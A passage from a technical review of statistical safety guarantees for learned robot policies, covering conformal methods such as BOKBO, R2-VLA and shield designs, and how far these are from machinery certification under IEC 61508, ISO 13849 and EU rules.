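SafeContract's conformal step uses demonstrations to set a normal range for commands and limits how often a normal command falls outside it. With that limit set at 5%, the range contained 97.9% of commands in new demonstrations. A robot can still fail or hurt someone when all its commands are within the range. Enforcing SafeContract's limits lowered task success slightly for all three policies, though the drops were not statistically significant. For ACT, success fell from 62% to 56% with 50 episodes per condition, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 25 percentage points.

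### Refusing the best of several bad actions

Many VLA systems sample several candidate actions and let another model pick the best one. This does not help when every candidate is dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Best of K Bad Options", adds a check that can reject the chosen action. A small network estimates the action's danger from the camera images, joint readings, task and action. The robot abstains if the estimate is above a threshold set by conformal risk control.

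The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, with eight candidates per decision and ten simulated pick-and-place tasks with groceries. Singh and colleagues split 1,250 recorded decisions into 500 for training the network, 375 for setting the threshold and 375 for testing, and repeated this for many random splits. Without abstention, 8.6% of executed actions led to a violation. With a 5% limit, the robot acted in 80% of cases, and 3.1% of its actions did.

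This is 64% of the improvement that a perfect predictor would bring, since a perfect predictor would remove all violations. Singh and colleagues report the share as 87%. A threshold chosen on held-out data without the conformal correction did almost as well in the typical split, with a violation rate of 3.4%. Its violation rate varied more across splits, from 2.0% to 14.3%, compared with 1.8% to 6.1% for BOKBO.

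The reported task success rate rose from 68% to 71%. The 71% probably excludes cases in which the robot abstained, because abstaining cannot complete a task and no fallback took over. If so, the robot succeeded in only 57% of all cases.

BOKBO did similarly well with π₀-FAST and with a second set of ten tasks, but the network needs separate training for each policy. When Singh and colleagues applied the network trained on OpenVLA-OFT to π₀-FAST, the violation rate among executed actions stayed within 5% in only 42% of splits.

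### How a force limit inflated the violation rate

Almost all violations in this study consist of too much contact force, so the results depend on where the limit lies. With a uniform limit of 50 N, the violation rate was 45%. But when Singh and colleagues replayed expert demonstrations in the simulator, 92% of those with butter and 22% of those with tomato sauce also went above 50 N. The limit was counting normal handling as unsafe. They replaced it with a separate limit for each task:

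limit = max(50 N, F₉₉ + 10 N),

where F₉₉ is the 99th percentile of the peak forces in the expert demonstrations. The limit for cream cheese stayed at 50 N, while ketchup got 99 N and butter 260 N. The violation rate fell to 8.6%, about a fifth of the earlier figure. The published rates for the ten tasks average only 4.9%, so the overall rate makes sense only if the harder tasks contributed more of the cases.

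The correction is reasonable for judging whether a robot handles objects as an expert would, but it is a poor measure of danger to people. A force of 260 N, roughly the weight of a 26 kg load, would be as harmful to a hand when the gripper is reaching for butter as in any other task. The forces also come from a simulator's contact calculations. Singh and colleagues say the central open question is whether these limits carry over to real robots.

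The method's reliability depends on the number of demonstrations. Results with 25 per task were nearly the same as with 50, but with five, the violation rate among executed actions stayed within its limit in only 61% of splits, compared with 86%.

### Why disagreement between candidates revealed so little

If the candidate actions differ widely, it seems natural to conclude that the policy is unsure. This signal would cost nothing extra, since the system has already sampled the candidates. But in the main BOKBO tests, the system made candidate k by adding random noise to a single action a₀:

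aₖ = a₀ + σξₖ,

where ξₖ is a random draw and σ sets the amount of noise. The difference between two candidates is σ(ξⱼ − ξₖ), which does not contain a₀ at all. Doubling σ doubles the disagreement, in safe and dangerous scenes alike.

The measurements match this. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with σ and almost none with violations. The same was true of a measure of the VLA's confidence in its chosen action. The learned network's score had a correlation of 0.38 in absolute value with violations, and only 0.14 with σ.

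Disagreement was more informative when the policy generated the candidates by randomly sampling action tokens. The magnitude of its correlation with violations rose to 0.20, and the confidence measure's rose to 0.25, but the learned network still did better, at 0.40. An engineer who wants to use disagreement as a warning therefore needs to know how the system generates its candidates.

### A theorem that claims too much

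BOKBO's rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and harmful. Its theorem repeats CORA's mistake of claiming a stronger guarantee, that an executed action has at most a 5% probability of being harmful. The rule allows up to 17 harmful executions in 375 calibration decisions, which would be 5.7% of executed actions if the robot acted in 300 of those decisions.

The error is easy to see when the danger score is a random number. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are harmful and the threshold lets the robot act half the time. Then 5% of all decisions are both executed and harmful, which satisfies the rule. But 10% of the executed actions are still harmful, twice the theorem's limit.

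The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score, so the claimed 5% limit on harm among executed actions should hold on average for a poor score as well as a good one. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, however, harm stayed within that limit in only 12% of splits when the score was candidate disagreement and 15% when it was the VLA's confidence, compared with 86% when it came from the learned network. The network's accuracy kept the rate low in those tests, but the theorem does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of executed actions are harmful, a tester could accept no more than eight harmful actions among 300 executed ones, for a single threshold chosen in advance.

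The 86% figure comes from an experiment with 250 decisions, and it rose to 94% with 1,250 decisions. Some splits are expected to exceed 5% even under the weaker claim, because conformal risk control limits only the average over calibration sets. However, the decisions came in groups of five, apparently one for each noise level. If the five share a starting scene, a random split can put near-copies of a calibration case into the test set, which makes the results look more reliable than they are.

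A single threshold also protected some tasks less than others. On the ketchup task, the violation rate stayed within 5% in only 71% of splits. With a separate threshold for each task, that figure rose to 93% for the worst task, but the robot acted in 74% of decisions, down from 80%. Each task then had about 38 calibration decisions, so few that the rule accepted no harmful executions.

The limit was less reliable in new conditions. Singh and colleagues trained the network without three of the hardest tasks and then tested it on them. The typical violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%, all above 5%, although they count the first two as successes. When the noise σ was 0.25, above the highest calibration value of 0.20, the violation rate was 8.7%, about the same as without BOKBO.

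### Asking what the user wants

A robot that declines to act can ask for help, and the kind of help it needs depends on the problem. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, separate an unclear instruction from a task the policy cannot do. Their system works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts what each would lead to.
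2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin".
3. A second vision-language model, the verifier, gives a probability to each outcome and to "none of the above", based on how well it fits the instruction.
4. A conformal threshold turns these probabilities into a set of plausible options.

If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and demonstrate the correct movement.

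Each of the 80 calibration episodes gets one score, which is one minus the lowest probability that the verifier gave to any correct option at any point in the episode. For the 85% target, the threshold is the 69th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 20%. Provided the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate, the method guarantees at least an 85% chance that the set contains every correct option. An option is correct if its outcome matches the instruction, so a movement that puts the cup in the right bin but knocks over a glass on the way could still count as correct.

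The tests used diffusion policies rather than VLAs. Diffusion policies produce actions by gradually refining random noise. One task was simulated, and a real Franka arm performed the other two, placing a cup and inserting a block. Each task had 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones, such as a request to move the cup "to a bin". Yuan and colleagues compared their system with Forewarn, a similar system without calibration. The robot gained from asking for clarification when instructions were ambiguous, with successes rising from 23 of 60 trials to 35 across the three tasks. With clear instructions, successes hardly changed, from 42 to 43.

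These success rates are below 85% but do not contradict the guarantee. When the policy cannot do the task, asking for a demonstration is the right response but does not count as a success. After the policy learned from corrections that people demonstrated, success rose to 47 of 60 trials with clear instructions and 43 of 60 with ambiguous ones. The corrected policy proposes different actions, so the verifier needs to be recalibrated.

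### Calling an expert often enough

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system calibrated on complete episodes. It gives the VLA stored demonstrations that resemble the current scene, so that the VLA can handle a new task without retraining. A small network estimates how far the VLA's proposed action is from what an expert would do. When the estimate is above a threshold, the expert chooses the action instead.

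The threshold affects when the expert steps in, which changes the rest of the episode. Liu and colleagues therefore run new calibration episodes for each of ten candidate thresholds instead of reusing old recordings. They count the failures and apply Learn then Test, dividing the 5% error probability among the ten thresholds. Of the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that results in the fewest calls to the expert. With 95% confidence, the probability that an episode fails is at most the chosen limit. Unlike most of the other guarantees, this one covers a whole episode and accounts for random variation in the calibration set.

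The tests covered three VLAs (MiniVLA, π₀-FAST and OpenVLA) on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 100 evaluation runs per task, all in simulation. R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of VLA and task set. In the other, it succeeded 78.9% of the time with a target of 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Average success was 9 to 11 percentage points higher than for the same VLAs without an expert.

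The permitted failure rates were very high, from 20% to 65%. The robot also depended heavily on the expert, which chose the action at 21% of decision points for MiniVLA, 33% for OpenVLA and 49% for π₀-FAST. On the set of long tasks, the expert acted at 66% of decision points for π₀-FAST, and the robot still failed in 57% of runs. For π₀-FAST, average success was 72.0% when the network selected when to call the expert, compared with 65.5% when the calls were equally frequent but random.

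The expert was another policy, trained on demonstrations that included the evaluation cases. A human expert would need to be available several times a minute and might respond more slowly. The guarantee covers the robot and its expert together, so changing the expert requires recalibration.

The success rates reported for π₀-FAST are also lower than the calibration test would suggest. Each set has ten tasks with 20 calibration demonstrations per task. If each demonstration supplies the starting point for one episode, there are 200 calibration episodes, and a threshold passes the test for an 80% target only if at most 25 of them fail, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the evaluation, π₀-FAST achieved only 79% to 83% on the three sets with that target. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall on all three, so the calibration episodes may have been easier than the evaluation episodes, or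 there may have been more than 200 of them.

R2-VLA can also store the expert's corrections and use them as demonstrations in later runs. This changes the robot's behavior, so the guarantee requires new calibration episodes after every update. In the tests with π₀-FAST, success rose over successive updates and the robot called the expert less often.

### Changing the action

A system can also keep the robot moving by choosing a different action. According to Liu and colleagues, ReconVLA (2026) uses conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of several candidate actions and executes the least uncertain one. This may lead to better actions, but the least uncertain one can still be harmful. In the main BOKBO tests, the VLA's confidence was almost unrelated to violations.

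VLSA (2025), also called AEGIS, is a plug-and-play layer that corrects the commands of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Gupta describes it as solving an optimization problem with a control barrier function at every step, which requires a model of the robot's motion. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that model and of the obstacle positions, which a VLA robot usually has to estimate from camera images.

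*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026) describes a design that keeps the guaranteed and learned parts strictly separate. A VLA and two other sources propose 16 candidate plans. A learned model predicts each plan's progress and its risk of causing a collision, getting stuck or failing, and uses these predictions to rank the plans. A shield with no learned parts then applies eight checks to each plan, including joint limits, collisions with mapped objects and whether the robot could still stop in time. The robot executes the highest-ranked plan that passes. If none passes, it tries to stop, back up, plan again or call a person, in that order.

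Zhong and colleagues ran each version of the system in 600 simulated episodes of long LIBERO tasks:

| Version | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With the learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| With the shield and a random choice of plan | 31% | 7% | 22% |

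The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the learned ranking lowered the collision rate from 4% to 3%, or from about 24 episodes to 18, which could easily be chance. The ranking more clearly reduced how often the robot got stuck, by about half, presumably because the robot could find a useful plan among those the shield allowed.

The system guarantees that every plan the robot selects passes all eight checks, however badly the learned model performs, because the program discards all other plans. This does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions, and about 18 of the 600 episodes with the full system (3%) had one. The checks rule out collisions only if the map and the robot model are both accurate, so at least one of these was evidently inaccurate in those episodes. The plans that passed also differed in safety, since choosing among them at random led to collisions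 in 7% of episodes.

The design also includes a conformal threshold for the predicted collision probability. This threshold affects how the system uses the learned estimates, but it cannot make the shield accept a plan. The reported accuracy is measured rather than guaranteed. With a threshold chosen to catch 90% of collisions in one dataset, the learned model missed 14% of the collisions in another.

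Speed is another reason to keep the parts separate. On the robot's computer, the eight checks took 14 milliseconds, while a decision with the learned ranking took 590 milliseconds, long enough for an arm moving at one meter per second to travel 59 cm. The controller therefore never waits for the ranking. If the ranking arrives too late, the robot applies only the shield to the policy's proposed action.

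### Guaranteed events and measured results

BOKBO bounds force violations, which are closer to physical harm than anything the other statistical guarantees bound, but it was tested only in simulation. In the three studies that used real robots, the guarantees bound either false alarms or errors in interpreting an instruction.

| Study | Policies and setting | What the guarantee covers | Measured without a guarantee |
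|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | VLAs; simulation and a real arm | False alarms in successful runs of familiar tasks | Failures caught; all results on new tasks |
| *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* | Single-task policies; simulation and real robots | False alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions | Failures caught |
| Gupta | Single-task policies; simulation | Normal commands that fall outside the expected range | How well each signal predicts failure |
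| Singh and colleagues | VLAs; simulation | Decisions that are both executed and harmful | Harm among executed actions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Diffusion policies; simulation and a real arm | Correct options missing from the set | Task success |
| Liu and colleagues | VLAs; simulation | Failure of a whole episode, with an expert on call | How often the robot needs the expert |
| Zhong and colleagues | A VLA with other planners; simulation | Selected plans pass the eight checks | Collisions; accuracy of the learned model |

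## How close are these methods to practical certification?

Machinery certification starts with the manufacturer listing the ways a machine could hurt someone and estimating how severe and how likely each injury is. The manufacturer then changes the design to remove the hazards it can. For those that remain, it specifies safety functions, which are fixed responses to stated dangers, such as "if a person comes within 1.3 meters, the arm stops within 0.6 seconds". It has to show that the sensors, logic and brakes behind each function meet the reliability required for that function.

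Strawn and Sokol (2023) suggested in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that regulators could use probabilistic safety filters and statistical guarantees as evidence for certification. The biggest obstacle is how low the required failure rates are.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Two standards set the usual reliability levels. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849 covers machinery and has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. For safety functions that a machine needs often, both standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to respond.

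ISO 13849 bases the required performance level (PL) on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Suppose an arm could break the wrist of someone who works beside it all day. If the arm moves slowly enough to avoid, the required level is PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If it moves too fast to avoid, the required level is PL e, which is ten times stricter.

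If failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Showing a rate directly, with 95% confidence, therefore takes 3/r hours without a failure:

| Dangerous failures per hour, below | Level | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1, PL b | 300,000 | 4 months |
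| 1 in 1 million | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | 300 million | 342 years |

A large fleet would log three million hours sooner. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026. If all of them worked around the clock with the same software, they would reach that total in a day and a half. But the robots come from competing companies that keep updating their software, and any failures would happen among people before anyone had certified the robots.

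Manufacturers of conventional machines avoid such tests by calculating the rate from the parts. Suppose a switch that cuts power to the motors fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. A machine with two of these switches in series, both tested every 24 hours, can no longer cut power only if both fail within the same day. If the failures are independent, this happens about (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If 2% of failures affect both switches at once, for instance because the cabinet overheats, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about 80 times higher but still meets PL d.

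Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 gives no such calculation for it. Instead, the standard prescribes development and testing techniques that become stricter at higher levels. Its 2010 edition lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward.

A trained network fits neither approach. Its mistakes don't come from parts breaking down at random, and it has no readable logic that a reviewer could check against a specification. Because the situations the robot meets vary, statistical testing is a natural way to assess the network. The question is whether the tests can demonstrate the required rates.

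### From a rate per decision to a rate per hour

Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, and so makes 100 mistakes a day. That is about four per hour. Even if only one mistake in 1,000 could injure someone, the rate of such mistakes would be about 4,000 times the PL d limit.

Conformal experiments typically use limits of 1% to 10%, per decision or per episode. To compare them with a rate per hour, multiply by the number of decisions or episodes in an hour:

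| Conformal limit | Cases per hour | Violations allowed per hour | Limit needed for 1 in 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per three-minute episode | 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 million episodes |
| 1% per three-minute episode | 20 | 0.2 | 1 in 20 million episodes |
| 1% per decision, ten decisions a second | 36,000 | 360 | 1 in 36 billion decisions |

The multiplication gives the right expected number even when the decisions depend on one another. The number of separate incidents can be much lower, because thirty bad decisions in a row may all belong to one collision. Many violations in the experiments are minor, such as pressing too hard on a carton. But a dangerous failure under ISO 13849 hurts nobody unless someone needs the safety function before the fault is repaired, so the standard's limit on injuries is stricter than it appears from the table.

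More calibration data does not solve the problem. A conformal threshold that allows one violation in 20 million episodes needs about 20 million calibration episodes, or a million hours of robot time. That is less than the three million hours needed for the direct test only because the conformal guarantee has no confidence level.

Conformal methods look closer to certification when a safety function is rarely needed. IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that a machine needs at most once a year, such as a relief system in a chemical plant, and it limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed. SIL 1 on this scale allows up to 10%, so an alarm that misses at most 5% of dangerous situations would seem to qualify. With one dangerous situation a year, it would miss at most one every 20 years on average, or about 6 per million hours, which is also within SIL 1 on the hourly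 scale. But a shield around a learned policy may have to step in ten times an hour, and with the same 5% limit it could miss one dangerous action every two hours.

The policy's safety matters even when a certifier looks only at the shield. Suppose the target is at most one harmful event per million hours. If the policy proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, the shield may miss at most one in 10,000 of those actions, but that limit drops to one in 10 million if the policy proposes ten an hour.

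### Standards for robots in late 2026

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly than before and incorporates the guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on contact with people. The standard is built around functions such as stopping and limiting speed. A manufacturer can use a motion-planning program that is not safety-rated if safety-rated functions can always stop the arm in time.

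Stopping is harder for humanoids because a robot that balances on two legs may fall when it loses power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* addresses these robots, but in mid-2026 it was still a committee draft. It also covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a buyers' guide, reports that five relevant ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots were unpublished when the guide was written. The revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, was awaiting final approval. According to the guide, the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job, so a buyer has to define the job before choosing a standard.

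China is starting on mandatory rules for humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on December 2, 2026, about whether to start developing several national standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. The requirements have not yet been set. An earlier draft guideline, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), set a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and evaluating what the robots can do.

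Work on AI in safety functions is also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, which offers information but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A more formal three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

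### The European rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of an injury, and manufacturers must estimate both. It sets no numerical failure rate and leaves such details to technical standards.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that must have third-party assessment. Two of these are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such a system built in. A learned shield could therefore need an outside assessor, while a learned policy with no safety function might not. It is open to dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, since the network learned its behavior but no longer changes.

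Two of the Regulation's rules for control systems are directly relevant to the methods for learned policies. A machine with self-evolving behavior must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which is close to what a shield enforces. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and the machine may not change its own settings where this could create a hazard. Adaptive conformal inference does change its own settings, shrinking the safety margin after a run of correct predictions. A designer could try to comply by fixing a minimum margin and letting the method only add to it, but would then need separate evidence that this minimum is adequate.

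The EU AI Act would have added requirements for data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ended the direct application of most of the Act's high-risk rules to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The same date applies to high-risk AI in other products that the Act still covers directly. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, apply from December 2, 2027. A timeline updated in October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

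Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that workers will lack AI-specific protection in the meantime. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show the driver why. The gap is real but may be narrower than it sounds, because the essential safety requirements apply in full even though no harmonized machinery standards on AI exist yet (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). If the forklift's braking counts as self-evolving, the Regulation also requires its control system to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But these records are only for showing compliance to a national authority that requests them, so the driver might still never see them.

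The amending law also redefines "safety component" to cover any component meant to prevent or reduce risks, and any component whose failure endangers people. Under this definition, a VLA that controls a heavy arm might be a safety component even if a separate shield provides all the protection. Whether it counts as high-risk depends on further conditions in the AI Act.

### Would a certifier accept a conformal bound?

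The Machinery Regulation's rules for control systems do not mention conformal prediction or any other statistical method. No standards body, aviation authority, or rail authority appears to have published a rule that accepts a conformal bound as proof that a system meets a required failure rate.

Conformal methods could still have a role in certification. Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the Commission has to reflect this in the new machinery requirements. A conformal limit is a probabilistic threshold that the developer defines in advance. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes an objective to provide quantified bounds on how well a model generalizes to new data. A conformal bound could contribute to that, but an aircraft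 maker would still have to connect it to the failure rate of the whole aircraft function. In rail, researchers have demonstrated conformal methods that draw calibrated boxes around signals in camera images, but this is not an approved practice.

For now, a conformal bound can realistically serve only as one part of a larger safety argument. DNV likewise places its own statistical bounds within a "broader assurance case". For example, a manufacturer could use a conformal bound to justify how often a robot slows down for people, while a rated laser scanner provides the protection that the certificate depends on.

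### Certifying the shield instead of the policy

Nobody can run a VLA for three million hours after every update, but engineers can analyze a small shield with conventional methods. The proposal is therefore to certify only the shield, the fallback and the sensors they use, so that retraining the policy does not require a new certificate.

Aviation engineers call this design run-time assurance. ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2017. A complex function flies the aircraft, a monitor checks whether the aircraft is nearing a limit, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if it is. The monitor, switch and recovery function need strong safety evidence, but the complex function can have less.

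The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have fainted during a hard turn or lost track of the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system performs the maneuver. It is credited with saving more than ten pilots.

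This system uses the same logic as a predictive shield with a backup maneuver, but its problem was easier. Mountains do not move, so the system can look up their locations on a stored map. One maneuver works in nearly every emergency, and engineers could test it thoroughly. The obstacles near a robot are people, who move and are not on any map, and no single fallback suits every situation.

A system that takes control can also cause accidents. MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The crashes show why a certifier would examine a shield's unnecessary interventions as closely as its missed ones, although MCAS was not itself a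 shield around an untrusted controller.

Conformal calibration can also make the shield's certificate depend on the policy, which removes the main advantage of certifying the shield. A margin calibrated on one policy's runs can fail when the robot's behavior changes, as with the cart whose motor ran backward. To avoid this, the designer needs margins that hold whatever the policy does, such as worst-case limits on braking and walking speed, or error rates measured separately for each true state.

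### What the shield can see

The main objection to certifying only the shield is that the shield itself often depends on learned perception. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, points out that a control barrier function does not by itself check whether the state estimate is valid. Or, who runs a company in this field, gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 m, it needs

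1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

to stop. A pallet blocks the camera's view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. But its map is out of date and shows an open aisle, and a controller that trusts the map accepts the command. Every calculation in the shield is correct, and the robot may still hit someone.

If the shield uses the same camera and network as the policy, both can miss the same person at the same moment, and a second copy of the network would add almost no protection. The two switches in the overheated cabinet have the same problem, but here the share of common failures may be close to 100% instead of 2%.

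Defenders of the approach reply that the shield can use separate, simpler sensors. A safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam without recognizing it, and many such scanners meet PL d. Joint torque sensors and pressure-sensitive skin can detect contact. These sensors can fail too, but manufacturers know how to estimate their failure rates, and the sensors are unlikely to fail for the same reason as a vision network.

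The drawback of simple sensors is that they make the robot very cautious. Machinery standards commonly assume that a person may walk toward the machine at 1.6 m/s. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s² takes 0.6 s to stop. In that time the person covers 0.96 m and the arm 0.35 m, so the arm has to start braking when anyone is within about 1.3 m. At a quarter of that speed, the distance falls to 0.4 m. At either speed, the arm could not hand someone a cup unless the robot also had a mode in which contact is gentle enough to be harmless. A scanner that sweeps a single plane at shin height would also miss a person leaning over a table.

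A developer will therefore want to let the camera override the scanner, for example when the object 0.8 m away is a cardboard box. Learned perception then becomes safety-critical. A network that can only make the robot more cautious wastes time when it is wrong, but one that can cancel a stop can injure someone, so it has to meet the reliability required of the safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, it may also need an outside assessor.

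The same distinction applies to Ståhl and Romani's forklift. If the driver watches the aisle as carefully as before, AI braking can only help, apart from false alarms. Once the driver or the employer relies on the braking, failing to detect a person is a failure of the protection.

### Physical limits and bad decisions

Some writers on robot safety think this discussion concentrates on the wrong problem. In their view, engineers already know how to keep a robot from hitting people or pressing too hard, whatever program controls it, but no one has a good safeguard against harmful choices of action. A robot that pours drain cleaner into a drinking glass may move slowly, touch no one and stay within every force limit. A knife on a table can be harmless near an adult but dangerous near a toddler. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies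 and found that most do concentrate on physical safety.

Others reply that enforcing physical limits is far from solved once the robot relies on learned perception. A speed limit near people protects them only if the robot detects them. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in factories, and homes are less orderly. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, every plan the robot selected had passed eight physical checks, yet 3% of episodes included a collision.

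How close these methods are to certification depends on the robot. For an arm at a fixed workstation with rated scanners and torque sensors, collision and force limits are mature engineering, and replacing the old program with a vision-language-action (VLA) model changes little about them. For a mobile robot that detects people with cameras, or has to touch them to do its job, there is still not enough evidence that those limits hold at the required rates. A caregiving robot that lifts someone out of bed, for example, cannot protect that person by keeping its distance.

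Protection against bad decisions is even harder to certify, because a safety function needs a specified hazard and a sensor that can detect it. For example, no simple sensor can distinguish drain cleaner from lemonade. A shield that stops a robot from serving the wrong one would need a learned model of what is in the bottle and what people drink, and that model's error rate would have to be bounded in the same way as any other learned component's.

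Certifiers can also deal with such hazards by restricting the robot's job, as the requirement for a "defined task and movement space" suggests. A robot that only moves brackets between two bins, with no chemicals or knives within reach, has few opportunities for a dangerous choice, and the manufacturer can list and guard against each one. This works well in a factory, but it removes much of the reason for using a VLA, which is that the robot can follow instructions its maker never anticipated. A household robot that accepts any request has no short list of hazards for a certifier to start from.
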